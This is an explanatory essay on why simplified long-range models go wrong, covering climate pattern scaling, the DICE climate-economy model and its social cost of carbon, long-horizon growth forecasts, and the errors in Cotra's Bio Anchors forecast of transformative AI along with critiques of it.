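Rainfall is harder to predict than temperature for every kind of model. On the benchmark's scale, pattern scaling's error was 0.08 for local temperature and 1.87 for local rainfall. Much of the rainfall error is unavoidable, since the parent model's three simulations differed by 1.35. Even so, pattern scaling is far less useful to planners for regional rainfall than for regional temperature.

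Complex models can produce detailed local maps, but their local forecasts can be inaccurate too. Fildes and Kourentzes compared the average of several general circulation models with measured temperatures at six places, including Athens and Khartoum. Ten years ahead, the models' errors were 2.7 times those of a no-change forecast. The simulations did not start from observed conditions, and some of the error was probably a constant offset, which would matter less for predicting the change in temperature.

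A linear rule also fails when forcing stops rising. If forcing stays at 2.1, the energy balance equation with κ fixed at 0.7 gives 1.1 degrees of warming. But the deep ocean gradually warms and takes up less heat, so κ falls towards zero and the warming rises towards 1.7 degrees. The simple equation would miss more than a third of that eventual warming. Adding a second equation for the deep ocean can fix this, and takes much less computation than a general circulation model. Pattern scaling has a related weakness when the world warms past a target and then cools, because it assigns the same local climate to a given global temperature during both warming and cooling.

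Soot and other small particles make pattern scaling less accurate because their effects are local and do not follow global temperature. They strongly affect the difference between day and night temperatures, and pattern scaling's error for the global average of that difference was 2.7 times ClimaX's.

A model that projects global temperature accurately can still get sea level wrong, because ice sheets change slowly and have thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ice sheet is stable until the world has warmed by 1.5 degrees, and that each further degree raises the sea by 4 millimetres a year. A straight line fitted to data from below 1.5 degrees would predict no rise from this ice sheet over a century at 3 degrees, but the actual rise would be 60 centimetres.

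An ice-sheet model could include the mechanism, but its modeller would have to set the threshold from physics or evidence about the distant past, and an error of half a degree would change the century's projected sea-level rise by 20 centimetres. The IPCC warns that further warming increases the risk of irreversible ice loss and of the Amazon rainforest dying back. We can't judge from the successful projections since 1970 how well either simple or complex models would forecast such changes, because Hausfather and colleagues tested only global average temperature, over decades in which it rose fairly steadily.

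## How far wrong have simplified economic projections gone?

Economic projections have missed by more than projections of global temperature. DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, allows a direct comparison because it contains both a very small climate model and a very small economic model. The economist William Nordhaus published the first version in 1992. DICE is an integrated assessment model, like the large ones that overestimated the cost of solar power, but it is far simpler.

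Economists use DICE mainly to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the value, in today's money, of all the future damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In principle, a tax of that size would make emitters pay for the harm they cause. The US government has used DICE and two similar models, FUND and PAGE, to value emissions when it weighs new regulations.

### A climate in six equations

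In DICE, one household and one firm stand for the whole world economy. Output depends on capital, labour and productivity, and producing it emits carbon dioxide. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions, aiming for the greatest total well-being over several centuries. Warming of T degrees destroys a share of output:

damage share = ψ · T²

In the 2016 version, 3 degrees of warming destroys 2.1% of output, so 6 degrees destroys 8.4%.

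The climate equations connect emissions to warming. Three of them track carbon in the atmosphere (A), the upper ocean (U) and the deep ocean (D). Each year,

change in A = E − b₁(A − r₁U)

change in U = b₁(A − r₁U) − b₂(U − r₂D)

change in D = b₂(U − r₂D)

E is the year's emissions, and r₁ and r₂ are the ratios between the reservoirs before industrialisation. Carbon flows from the air into the ocean whenever the air holds more than its old share, at a speed set by b₁. A fourth equation turns atmospheric carbon into forcing, F, by adding a fixed amount for each doubling, plus an allowance for other gases. The last two calculate the warming of the surface, T, and of the deep ocean, T_D:

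change in T = c₁[F − λT − c₃(T − T_D)]

change in T_D = c₄(T − T_D)

This is an energy balance model with a deep ocean that gradually warms. λ is again the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming, c₃ plays the same role as the ocean heat uptake κ, and c₁ sets how quickly the surface responds.

Nordhaus kept the climate model this small because the planner's problem would otherwise be impossible to solve. Emissions cause warming, warming reduces output, and output determines later emissions, so the computer has to work out the climate and the economy together for a huge number of possible policies. *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2022) cites a leading Earth system model that needs more than 3,000 processor-hours to simulate a single year. One 300-year run would take a single processor about a century.

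### Warming that arrives too late

The small climate model in DICE got the timing of warming badly wrong. In *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2020) added a sudden pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, about ten years of current fossil fuel emissions, to six economic models. They compared the resulting warming with that in 256 climate science models, made by pairing each of 16 carbon cycle models with each of 16 temperature response models.

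In the climate science models, temperature peaks about ten years after the pulse and then stays high. The ocean warms slowly, which delays the full effect of the extra carbon, but it also slowly absorbs carbon from the air. These two processes nearly cancel, probably because the same mixing of surface and deep water drives both.

Warming took far longer to peak in most of the economic models: 68 years in PAGE, 128 in FUND and 180 in the 2016 version of DICE. The 2013 version of DICE took 55 years, so Nordhaus's update made the model less accurate on this test. The only economic model without a long delay was also one of the simplest. Golosov and colleagues, who built it, assumed that temperature responds to carbon immediately, which Dietz and colleagues call a reasonable approximation.

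Timing matters so much because economists discount future losses, giving them less weight the later they occur. At a discount rate of 2% a year, after allowing for economic growth, damage worth 1% of output counts as 0.82% if it happens in ten years and 0.03% if it happens in 180. A model that delays the damage therefore undervalues it. The delay also makes the result too sensitive to the discount rate. Lowering the rate from 2% to 1% raises the value of the early damage by about 10%, but raises the value of the late damage almost sixfold.

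The other fault concerns the ocean and forests, which absorb carbon less effectively as they take up more of it and as the world warms, partly because warm water holds less carbon dioxide. Most of the economic models remove carbon at a rate that does not depend on how much the air already contains. When Dietz and colleagues held emissions at their 2015 level, yearly uptake kept rising in all the economic models except FUND, but fell in a simple climate model built to reproduce the behaviour of Earth system models.

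To find out how much this matters for policy, Dietz and colleagues connected different climate models to DICE's economy. The delay and the missing feedbacks each made the best carbon price too low by a similar amount. They also found that DICE projects too much warming in the long run, which makes it falsely appear impossible to keep warming below 2 degrees.

### The same equations with better numbers

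These results could suggest that DICE's climate model is too simple, but Folini and colleagues kept the form of its carbon and temperature equations and changed the numbers. They disagree with Dietz and colleagues, whom they read as concluding that economists should replace such models.

They could not take the numbers from measured temperatures alone, because other gases, soot and volcanoes have also affected the record, and nobody can separate the influences precisely. Instead, they fitted the equations to the average of a group of large climate models. They used two artificial experiments, one for each half of the model:

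- To fit the carbon equations, they added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air and tracked how much remained over the next century.
- To fit the temperature equations, they quadrupled carbon dioxide overnight and tracked the warming.

They then checked the refitted model on two tests that they had not used for fitting. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, doubling in 70 years. The other runs from 1850 to 2100, using historical emissions followed by four pathways ranging from very low to very high.

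The original DICE failed both of the artificial experiments. It left too much carbon in the air, and it warmed more slowly than any of the large models. The second fault follows from the values of a few parameters. The surface adjusts to a change in forcing over roughly

1 / [c₁(λ + c₃)]

years. With the 2016 values, converted from DICE's five-year steps to single years, c₁ is 0.020, λ is 1.19 and c₃ is 0.088, which gives about 39 years. The refitted values are 0.137, 1.06 and 0.73, which give about four years.

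On the more realistic tests, however, the original model did reasonably well. Its warming was within the range of the large models when carbon dioxide rose gradually and on most of the emissions pathways. On those pathways, the excess carbon made the model too warm while the slow response made it too cool, so the errors offset each other. Offsetting errors had also helped J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection succeed. DICE's errors no longer cancelled out on the pathway with the deepest emissions cuts, where it clearly warmed too much. The refitted version passed all four tests, although it also did poorly on that pathway.

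Refitting the model hardly changed the social cost of carbon when Folini and colleagues kept Nordhaus's economic assumptions. It made more difference to other results:

- The world warms by about one degree less in the long run, with or without climate policy. Under the planner's best policy, warming reaches about 3 degrees instead of more than 4.
- If industry stopped emitting at once, warming would stay below 1.7 degrees. In the original model, even this would not keep it below 2 degrees.
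- The social cost of carbon is less sensitive to discounting. On a high-emissions pathway, the two versions roughly agree when the discount rate net of growth is about 3%. At 4% the original gives a figure about 20% lower than the refitted version, and at 1% a figure about 30% higher.

The original numbers would have given a government roughly the right social cost of carbon if its discount rate was near 3%, but the wrong answer about whether the world could still meet a 2-degree target. Most of the error in both cases came from the parameters, and correcting them took no extra equations and almost no extra computing. The large models were still needed to supply the targets for the fitting, so the refitted version will contain any error they share.

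### What better numbers cannot repair

Some of the faults are structural. In DICE's carbon equations, the fraction of a pulse that remains in the air after a given time is the same for 100 billion tonnes as for 5,000 billion. The real fraction should be higher for the larger pulse, but no values of b₁ and b₂ can produce that difference. Dietz and colleagues identified this missing feedback. Folini and colleagues also suspect that a model with three carbon reservoirs has too few speeds of adjustment to perform equally well when emissions soar and when they fall to almost nothing.

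Simplifying further can also cause errors. The model by Golosov and colleagues does well in the pulse test because its temperature responds to carbon without delay, but Folini and colleagues point out that this means the temperature must begin to fall as soon as the carbon in the air does. The model therefore cannot represent some of the most important features of a world that has stopped emitting.

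Disagreement among the large climate models now matters more than the original error in fitting. Folini and colleagues also fitted DICE's equations to one of the large models that warm most and one of those that warm least, and the resulting estimates of the social cost of carbon differed by a factor of about four. Economists often try to represent this uncertainty by changing only the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This made the lowest estimate about 15% too high and the highest about 10% too low, because the large models also differ in how fast they warm.

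That factor of four depends on the assumption that damage rises with the square of warming. If damage rises with the cube, the gap between the extreme climate models can reach a factor of almost eight, and if it rises in a straight line, the gap is much smaller. A squared and a cubed damage equation that both give 2.1% of output at 3 degrees would give 8.4% and 16.8% at 6 degrees. Economists have no record of a world economy at either temperature, and no trusted larger model of damage to fit their equation to. The climate half of DICE was easier to repair because climate scientists already had better models to compare it with.

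In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) describe major changes they have since made to the carbon and climate parts of the model.

### Twenty-five years of revisions

Some of DICE's projections are now old enough to check against what happened. Nordhaus (2018), in *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, reran the 1992 version, which used data from the mid-1980s, and compared its projections for 2015 with the 2015 values in the latest version.

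| 2015 | Projected in 1992 | Value in latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| World output (trillions of 2010 dollars) | 78 | 105 |
| Industrial emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 42.3 | 35.7 |
| CO₂ in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 400 |
| Warming (degrees) | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| Social cost of carbon (2010 dollars per tonne) | 4.54 | 30.98 |

The carbon dioxide projection was almost exactly right, even though the emissions projected for that year were 18% too high. The temperature projection was more accurate than it looks in the table. Folini and colleagues consider 0.85 degrees low compared with observations and use 1.1 degrees for 2015, which is close to the 1992 projection.

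The economy was much larger than projected. Part of the difference comes from a change in measurement. Economists used to compare countries' output at market exchange rates, but they now adjust for differences in prices between countries, which makes poorer countries' economies look bigger.

The last row shows how far Nordhaus's estimate of the social cost of carbon moved as he changed the model. It is not a measured outcome, because the social cost of carbon is always an output of the model. He calculated the 1992 figure in retrospect. To find out why the estimate moved, he started with the 1992 version and introduced the changes one at a time.

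| Change | Effect on the 2015 social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Carbon cycle | +66% |
| Damage equation | +59% |
| Weight given to future well-being | +47% |
| Level of output in 2015 | +36% |
| Productivity growth | +15% |
| Climate equations | +8% |
| Climate parameters | +2% |
| Emissions per unit of output | −9% |

The effects multiply and, together with a few remaining changes, account for the nearly sevenfold increase. Nordhaus concludes that the economic parts of the model are the least precise, and grouping the steps supports this. Changes to the damage equation, the weight on future well-being, the level of output and productivity growth together multiply the social cost of carbon by about 3.7. Changes to the carbon cycle and climate multiply it by about 1.8. The weight on future well-being is partly a value judgement rather than a forecast, but the other three economic changes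 still multiply the social cost of carbon by 2.5.

The largest single step was nevertheless the new carbon cycle, whose equations and numbers later proved to leave too much carbon in the air. Some of that 66% may therefore have been a new error. A revision doesn't show that the new projection is more accurate, and nobody can yet check a projection for 2100 against the outcome.

The revisions for 2100 are much larger than those for 2015. Projected world output rose from $219 trillion to $816 trillion, and projected warming rose from 3.2 to 4.3 degrees. The early versions assumed that productivity growth would fall sharply after 2025, so that output per person would grow by only about 0.8% a year after 2015. In the 2016 version, it grows by about 1.9% a year. This difference of about one percentage point is hard to detect over a few years, but over the rest of the century it multiplies the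 final level of output per person by more than two and a half.

Nordhaus also divided each revision by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty (one standard deviation). The ratios for output, damage and the social cost of carbon were all close to one, so the revisions were about as large as those estimates implied. This is mildly reassuring, but Nordhaus made the uncertainty estimates long after 1992, so readers of the original projections did not have them. Nordhaus also points out that the true errors in 2100 may be larger than the revisions so far.

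### Growth over 25 years

Few economists publish growth forecasts for several decades ahead, so most of the evidence comes from backtests. In a backtest covering ten economic variables, Lunsford and West found that a suitable simple model was reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, but not 50 years ahead.

Results vary a lot between countries and variables. The table shows how often the outcome fell inside a range that should have contained it 68% of the time. For growth, inflation and other variables that tend to return to a normal level, the range comes from a model with one parameter for how long shocks last. For interest rates and other variables that wander, it comes from a random walk.

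| Years ahead | Returns to normal: typical | Returns to normal: middle half of cases | Wanders: typical | Wanders: middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 61–80% | 70% | 58–77% |
| 25 | 66% | 53–78% | 72% | 39–84% |
| 50 | 54% | 28–80% | 78% | 44–89% |

A forecaster who uses the random walk to project one country's interest rate 25 years ahead could easily have ranges that contain the outcome only 39% of the time, or as much as 84%, and can't know beforehand which to expect. Chance alone would produce much of this spread, because each country has so few separate 25-year periods.

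The choice between models matters so much because of the width of the ranges. Suppose a growth rate fluctuates independently each year with standard deviation σ, and a forecaster has T years of data. The forecast of its average over the next h years has variance

σ²(1/h + 1/T)

With 48 years of data, the 68% range for the next 25 years is about 0.25σ either side of the forecast. If σ is 3 percentage points, that is plus or minus 0.74 points. If the forecaster instead treats every shock as permanent, the variance is

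s²(h + 1)(2h + 1) / 6h

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. For the same data, s is about 1.4σ, and the range becomes about 4.2σ either side, or 17 times as wide. In the backtests, the random walk's ranges for this kind of variable were typically 14 times as wide as those of the model with independent years.

An earlier version of Lunsford and West's study, from 2021, compared the best of these models with the official projections of the US Social Security Administration, which looks up to 75 years ahead and relies more on judgement than on a formal model. The two sets of projections were broadly similar for growth in output and productivity over 25 years, but differed for inflation and interest rates. The simple models gave wider ranges than the gap between the agency's high-cost and low-cost scenarios, and a distinctly lower forecast for long-term interest rates.

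*Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives that forecast as 1%, with a range from −1.7% to 3.7%. US long-term rates have since risen above 4%. The forecast is for a 25-year average, so a few years of data cannot refute it, but the agency's higher figure looks better so far. A random walk starts from the latest value, and rates in 2020 were unusually low.

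### Borrowing from other countries

One country's history provides too little data to fit a detailed forecasting model, but countries' histories resemble one another in some respects. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses these similarities to fit a model with more than 800 parameters. Its data cover income per person from 1900 to 2017 in 113 countries, which hold 97% of the world's population, although many of the series begin only in 1950.

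The core of the model is one equation:

y(i,t) = f(t) + c(i,t)

y is the logarithm of income per person in country i in year t. The common factor f follows the rich countries and affects everyone, and its growth rate can drift over time. The gap c shows how far a country is above or below that common path, and tends to return slowly to a normal level. For the typical country, half of an unusual gap closes in about 230 years. The model also allows groups of countries, such as the former Soviet bloc, to move together.

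To keep the model manageable, Müller and colleagues discarded movements shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, which reduced each country's 118 yearly figures to 17 numbers. They also gave each parameter a starting range of plausible values to prevent extreme estimates for countries with little data. Fitting the model took minutes.

To measure the gain from pooling, they used the same model to forecast each country as if it had no data on the others. The ranges were usually much wider, and some forecasts were absurd. The model projected that South Korea's rapid growth would continue until its income per person was more than six times that of the United States in 100 years, and that the Central African Republic's economy would keep shrinking. With all 113 countries in the model, Korea's growth slows and poor countries tend to catch up a little. Pooling made little difference for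 countries such as Denmark and Ecuador.

Pooling works here, as it did for the winners of recent forecasting competitions, because the model learns its many parameters from many series. But a narrower and more plausible range is not necessarily more accurate, and Müller and colleagues did not score the pooled and single-country forecasts against later outcomes.

A backtest of the pooled model used data up to 1977 to forecast each country's position relative to the common path 20, 30 and 40 years later. If the model had been well calibrated, a quarter of the outcomes would have fallen in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. Instead, 57% did at 20 years and 46% at 40 years, so the forecasts were too optimistic about many countries. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated. The Latin American debt crisis and the collapse of the Soviet bloc came after 1977 and hit many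 countries at once, so the 113 outcomes are much less informative than 113 independent tests would be.

Even with all this information, the model's 100-year forecasts span a very wide range. Its middle forecast is that the world's average income per person will grow by 2.0% a year, with a 67% range from 1.1% to 3.0%. Over a century, income would multiply by about 7 at the middle rate, 3 at the low end and 19 at the high end. The 1992 version of DICE assumed growth well below this range, and the 2016 version assumed growth close to the middle of it.

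The range for average growth is narrower over 100 years than over 50 because good and bad decades partly offset each other. But the range for the level of income is wider, because even a small difference in growth compounds for twice as long.

Most of the range's width depends on how much the underlying growth rate of the rich countries drifts from one generation to the next, which can barely be estimated from the data. Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of records hardly changed their starting assumption about this drift. Halving the assumed drift narrowed the range for the world to about 1.5–2.9% a year, while raising it by half widened the range to 0.7–3.1%. A more detailed model could not settle this question without more historical data.

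### Optimism in official forecasts

Nordhaus's early projections of growth were too low, but official forecasts have more often been too high. In *Growth: Now and Forever?* (2014), Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro found that growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were too optimistic, and more so at longer horizons. They also found that the longer-range forecasts IMF and World Bank staff prepared to judge whether countries could repay their debts were more optimistic than past growth around the world would justify.

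Forecasters tended to expect countries that had recently grown fast to continue doing so, and the single-country forecast for South Korea has the same fault. In both cases, a rough average of other countries' experience would have helped correct the forecasts. The optimism is therefore a poor argument for more detailed models of the country concerned, because even a very simple method could have included the missing information about other countries.

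### The best case for detail

Agent-based models are the most ambitious attempts at detail. They simulate many households and firms, each following its own rules, and add up the results. Most economists treated them as tools for exploring ideas, because they had too many adjustable numbers to forecast with. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna et al., 2023) presents one of Austria's economy, with millions of households and firms across all industries. In backtests up to three years ahead, its forecasts were competitive with those of standard statistical models and the equilibrium models that central banks use.

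This is strong evidence that detail need not ruin a forecast. The modellers took most of the parameter values directly from national accounts, business registers and the census instead of estimating them from a short history of booms and recessions, so the model could have a great many parameters without much estimation variance. The model can also forecast individual industries, which a model of total output cannot do.

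Three years is far short of a long-range forecast. The accounts and registers describe how Austrian industries were connected at one date, but over two or three decades firms close, industries shrink and new ones appear. A forecast for 2050 would also need rules for those changes, and a modeller would have little more history to fit them to than Müller and colleagues had for the drift in growth.

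## What went wrong in the best-known simple model of AI timelines?

The yearly growth rates in the model were far too low. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when developers would be able to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the draft at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, and it shaped how many people in that field thought about the future. It put the median date in the early 2050s, and most people who follow the subject now expect transformative AI sooner.

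### A date from a division

The arrival of transformative AI depends on research ideas, money, chips, data, regulation and much else, and nobody can model all of it. Cotra simplified the problem by asking only when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative model. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, there were good reasons to focus on computation. Many neural network designs were decades old and only began to perform well when researchers had more computing power, and larger training runs had improved models in a fairly regular way.

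Cotra's model leaves out a great deal to stay tractable. She expected these omissions to make it overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could slow progress, and understate it in the long term, because researchers would find other routes.

In its barest form, the model is a division:

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth)

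Both quantities are measured in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as extra computation. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. If a transformative model needs 10³⁵, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹² from GPT-3's level.

### Six guesses about the brain

Estimating the compute needed was the hard part. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. There is no single answer, so the report uses six estimates, called the biological anchors.

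The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, which is only about 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ a second. Cotra raised the estimate a lot, partly because machines usually learn less efficiently than children, and partly because companies had already used nearly that much computation without producing transformative AI.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. She multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²¹ animals and 10⁴ operations per second for each animal, which gives 10⁴¹ operations.

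Three more anchors scale up current neural networks until they do about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Their formula is

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model needs to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. H is the "effective horizon length" (unrelated to the forecast horizon), which is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of stretches of length H that training requires, and it grows with the size of the model. If F is 10¹⁶, H is 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) and N is 10¹⁴, training takes F × H × N = 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty because anything from one second to several years seemed plausible, and therefore split the range into short, medium and long.

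The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing power but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
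| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The weights, added from the top, total 35% before the medium-horizon anchor and 65% once it is included. The median therefore falls within that anchor, close to twelve factors of ten above GPT-3.

The model projected the available compute from three trends. After a rapid increase up to 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Each trend had a ceiling. Spending, for example, could not exceed 1% of the largest national economy. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

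### What the measurements showed

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published a version of the model with the feedback that Bio Anchors had left out, in which AI systems help with the research that improves AI. That moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and the blogger Scott Alexander applied the comparison to Bio Anchors in a 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

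Physical training compute had grown about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had become 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected overall growth by a factor of 3.6 a year. This looks like a slip, because 3.6 is also the measured figure for physical compute alone. Doubling every two years is a factor of 1.41 a year, and halving prices every two and a half years is a factor of 1.32. Multiplying these by 1.3 for algorithms gives only 2.4. Davidson's original model assumed about 2.5.

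The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by twelve factors of ten at each rate.

| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | Years | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Cotra's trends after 2025 | 31 | 2051 |
| 3.6 | Alexander's figure for the assumed rate | 22 | 2042 |
| 4.7 | Cotra's trends, with measured physical compute | 18 | 2038 |
| 5.6 | Cotra's trends, with measured algorithmic progress | 16 | 2036 |
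| 10.7 | Both measured | 12 | 2032 |

This calculation is cruder than Cotra's, which had faster growth before 2025 and ceilings later, but its result is within a year of the published median.

### Why a wrong rate does so much damage

If Cotra had the growth rate right but the compute requirement wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date would be off by 2.6 years, because effective compute that grows 2.4-fold a year takes that long to grow tenfold. The error would be the same whether the target was six or eighteen factors of ten away.

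An error in the growth rate, by contrast, compounds every year. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 3.0 a year instead of 1.3, effective compute is 2.3 times larger than expected after one year, 65 times larger after five, about 4,300 times after ten and 18 million times after twenty. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 2.4, the forecast date moves forward by about ten years for a target six factors of ten away, and by about twenty years for a target twelve away.

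A fixed quantity can still matter a great deal if the forecaster is unsure of it by many factors of ten. At Cotra's growth rates, compute takes 13 years to grow from 10³² to 10³⁷, so the choice between short, medium and long horizons matters, although Alexander argues that it makes little difference over such a range. At the measured rate, the same growth takes about five years. Faster growth makes the compute requirement less important, so Alexander's argument works better as a comment on the corrected model than as a defence of the original.

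### How the algorithm estimate went wrong

Cotra admitted to having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and relied mainly on a single paper, in which Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 newer designs needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year.

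Cotra then lowered the estimate. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark such as image classification but not on a transformative task, so progress on the benchmark seemed likely to overstate progress on the task. The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research in which measured algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious efficiency gains, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, so it understated progress on harder ones. If Cotra had kept the factor of 1.7, the simple sum would have given 2044. The adjustment accounts for about seven years of the error, and the choice of evidence accounts for more.

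The newer figure has better support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, collects three estimates, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues. They imply that algorithms improve by a factor of roughly three to four a year. But the model assumes that better algorithms simply multiply compute, which is doubtful. Crox notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale, so the gain from switching depends on how much compute a developer already has.

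Treating the growth rates as single numbers also made the forecast overconfident, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out about two years after the report came out. Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute needed but fixed values for the price and algorithmic trends, so the model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those that now seem likely. If growth could be anywhere from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 10.7 a year, reaching the same target could take anywhere from 12 to 31 years.

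Unaided judgement did no better. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated future spending, prices and algorithmic progress. Using those estimates in Cotra's model, with the compute requirement unchanged, moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Before the end of 2022, a training run had already cost more than they forecast for the largest run in 2024.

### Was it only one parameter?

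Alexander holds that the structure of Bio Anchors was sound, because progress since 2020 has come from building larger data centres and researchers can measure technical improvements as multiples of compute. On this view, correcting two parameters would have given a forecast that looked prescient six years later, and correcting only the algorithmic progress parameter would have come very close.

The arithmetic partly supports Alexander's case. Correcting algorithmic progress moves the date from 2051 to 2036, most of the way to 2032. But correcting physical compute and leaving algorithms at 1.3 moves it to 2038, nearly as far, so whichever rate is corrected first accounts for most of the change. Measured in factors of ten per year, algorithms account for a bit more than half of the shortfall. Cotra also expected a burst of spending before 2025, which helps his case because the measured growth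 of those years is then not a fair test of trends meant for later.

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model is harder to explain by one parameter, because Crox changed two. Faster growth alone moved the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³², based on a rough guess that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and this change alone moved the date to 2032. The two together gave late 2028 in the central case, and Crox's overall estimate, which also allowed for slower and faster scenarios, was about 2030. Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers, but that result also depends on the lower compute requirement.

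Cotra's model gives 2032 with faster growth rates, but it would also give 2032 with the original growth rates and a compute requirement of about 4 × 10²⁷ instead of 10³⁵. An early date therefore doesn't show which number was wrong. Measurements show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but the compute requirement will stay unknown until someone trains a transformative model. DICE's climate equations had a similar fault, which economists fixed with numbers from trusted climate models. AI forecasters have no comparable source for the compute requirement.

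One reader of Alexander's review suggested that if the estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable again. The reader also noted that Cotra's 2022 revision, which brought the median down to 2040, made about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom over that parameter because there was hardly any other research to use. The reader's suspicion can't be proved, but it is a reason to doubt that Cotra's errors were independent of one another.

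The measured rate could also mislead forecasters. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it grows about five-million-fold in twelve years. Crox estimated that this pace could last only until around 2030, after which a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation of models. A forecaster who uses 10.7 in the calculation and gets 2032 is extending a trend that Crox, who popularised the correction, expected to slow.

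### The objection that the method cannot work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the whole approach in 2021. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

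Yudkowsky argues that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how fast knowledge of algorithms advances, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Moravec could extrapolate only the first, and not knowing even one of the other two was enough to ruin the forecast. Yudkowsky compares this with an invented law by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of this law could not predict the year of the disaster without knowing the current threshold.

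Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions the report does not make, and that the framework was better for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the year it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on the arrival date. If the model gives only an upper limit, an early arrival would not count against it. But Cotra also gave 2050 as a median estimate, which should be equally likely to be too early or too late.

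A 2026 reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong restates Yudkowsky's case in terms of rough estimation. If a forecaster multiplies five guesses and each is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. The errors cancel this way only if every guess is roughly right. One guess with no connection to reality spoils the product, and averaging several such guesses does not help. According to the reply, the nematodes suggest that some of Cotra's guesses were of this kind. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the median barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor remains. He is right about the median, but the extreme anchors still affect the estimated chances of a very early or very late date, which a cautious planner needs.

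The evidence so far partly supports both sides. The forecast went wrong because of an unknown that Yudkowsky had named, the pace of algorithmic progress. But this turned out to be a measurable quantity that rose fairly steadily, and better data from 2020 to 2025 would have improved the estimate a great deal. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach that nobody could express as a multiple of compute. Alexander saw no change on that scale by February 2026. Yudkowsky's broader argument for early dates allowed for either existing methods succeeding quickly or new ones replacing them, and the first seems to be happening.

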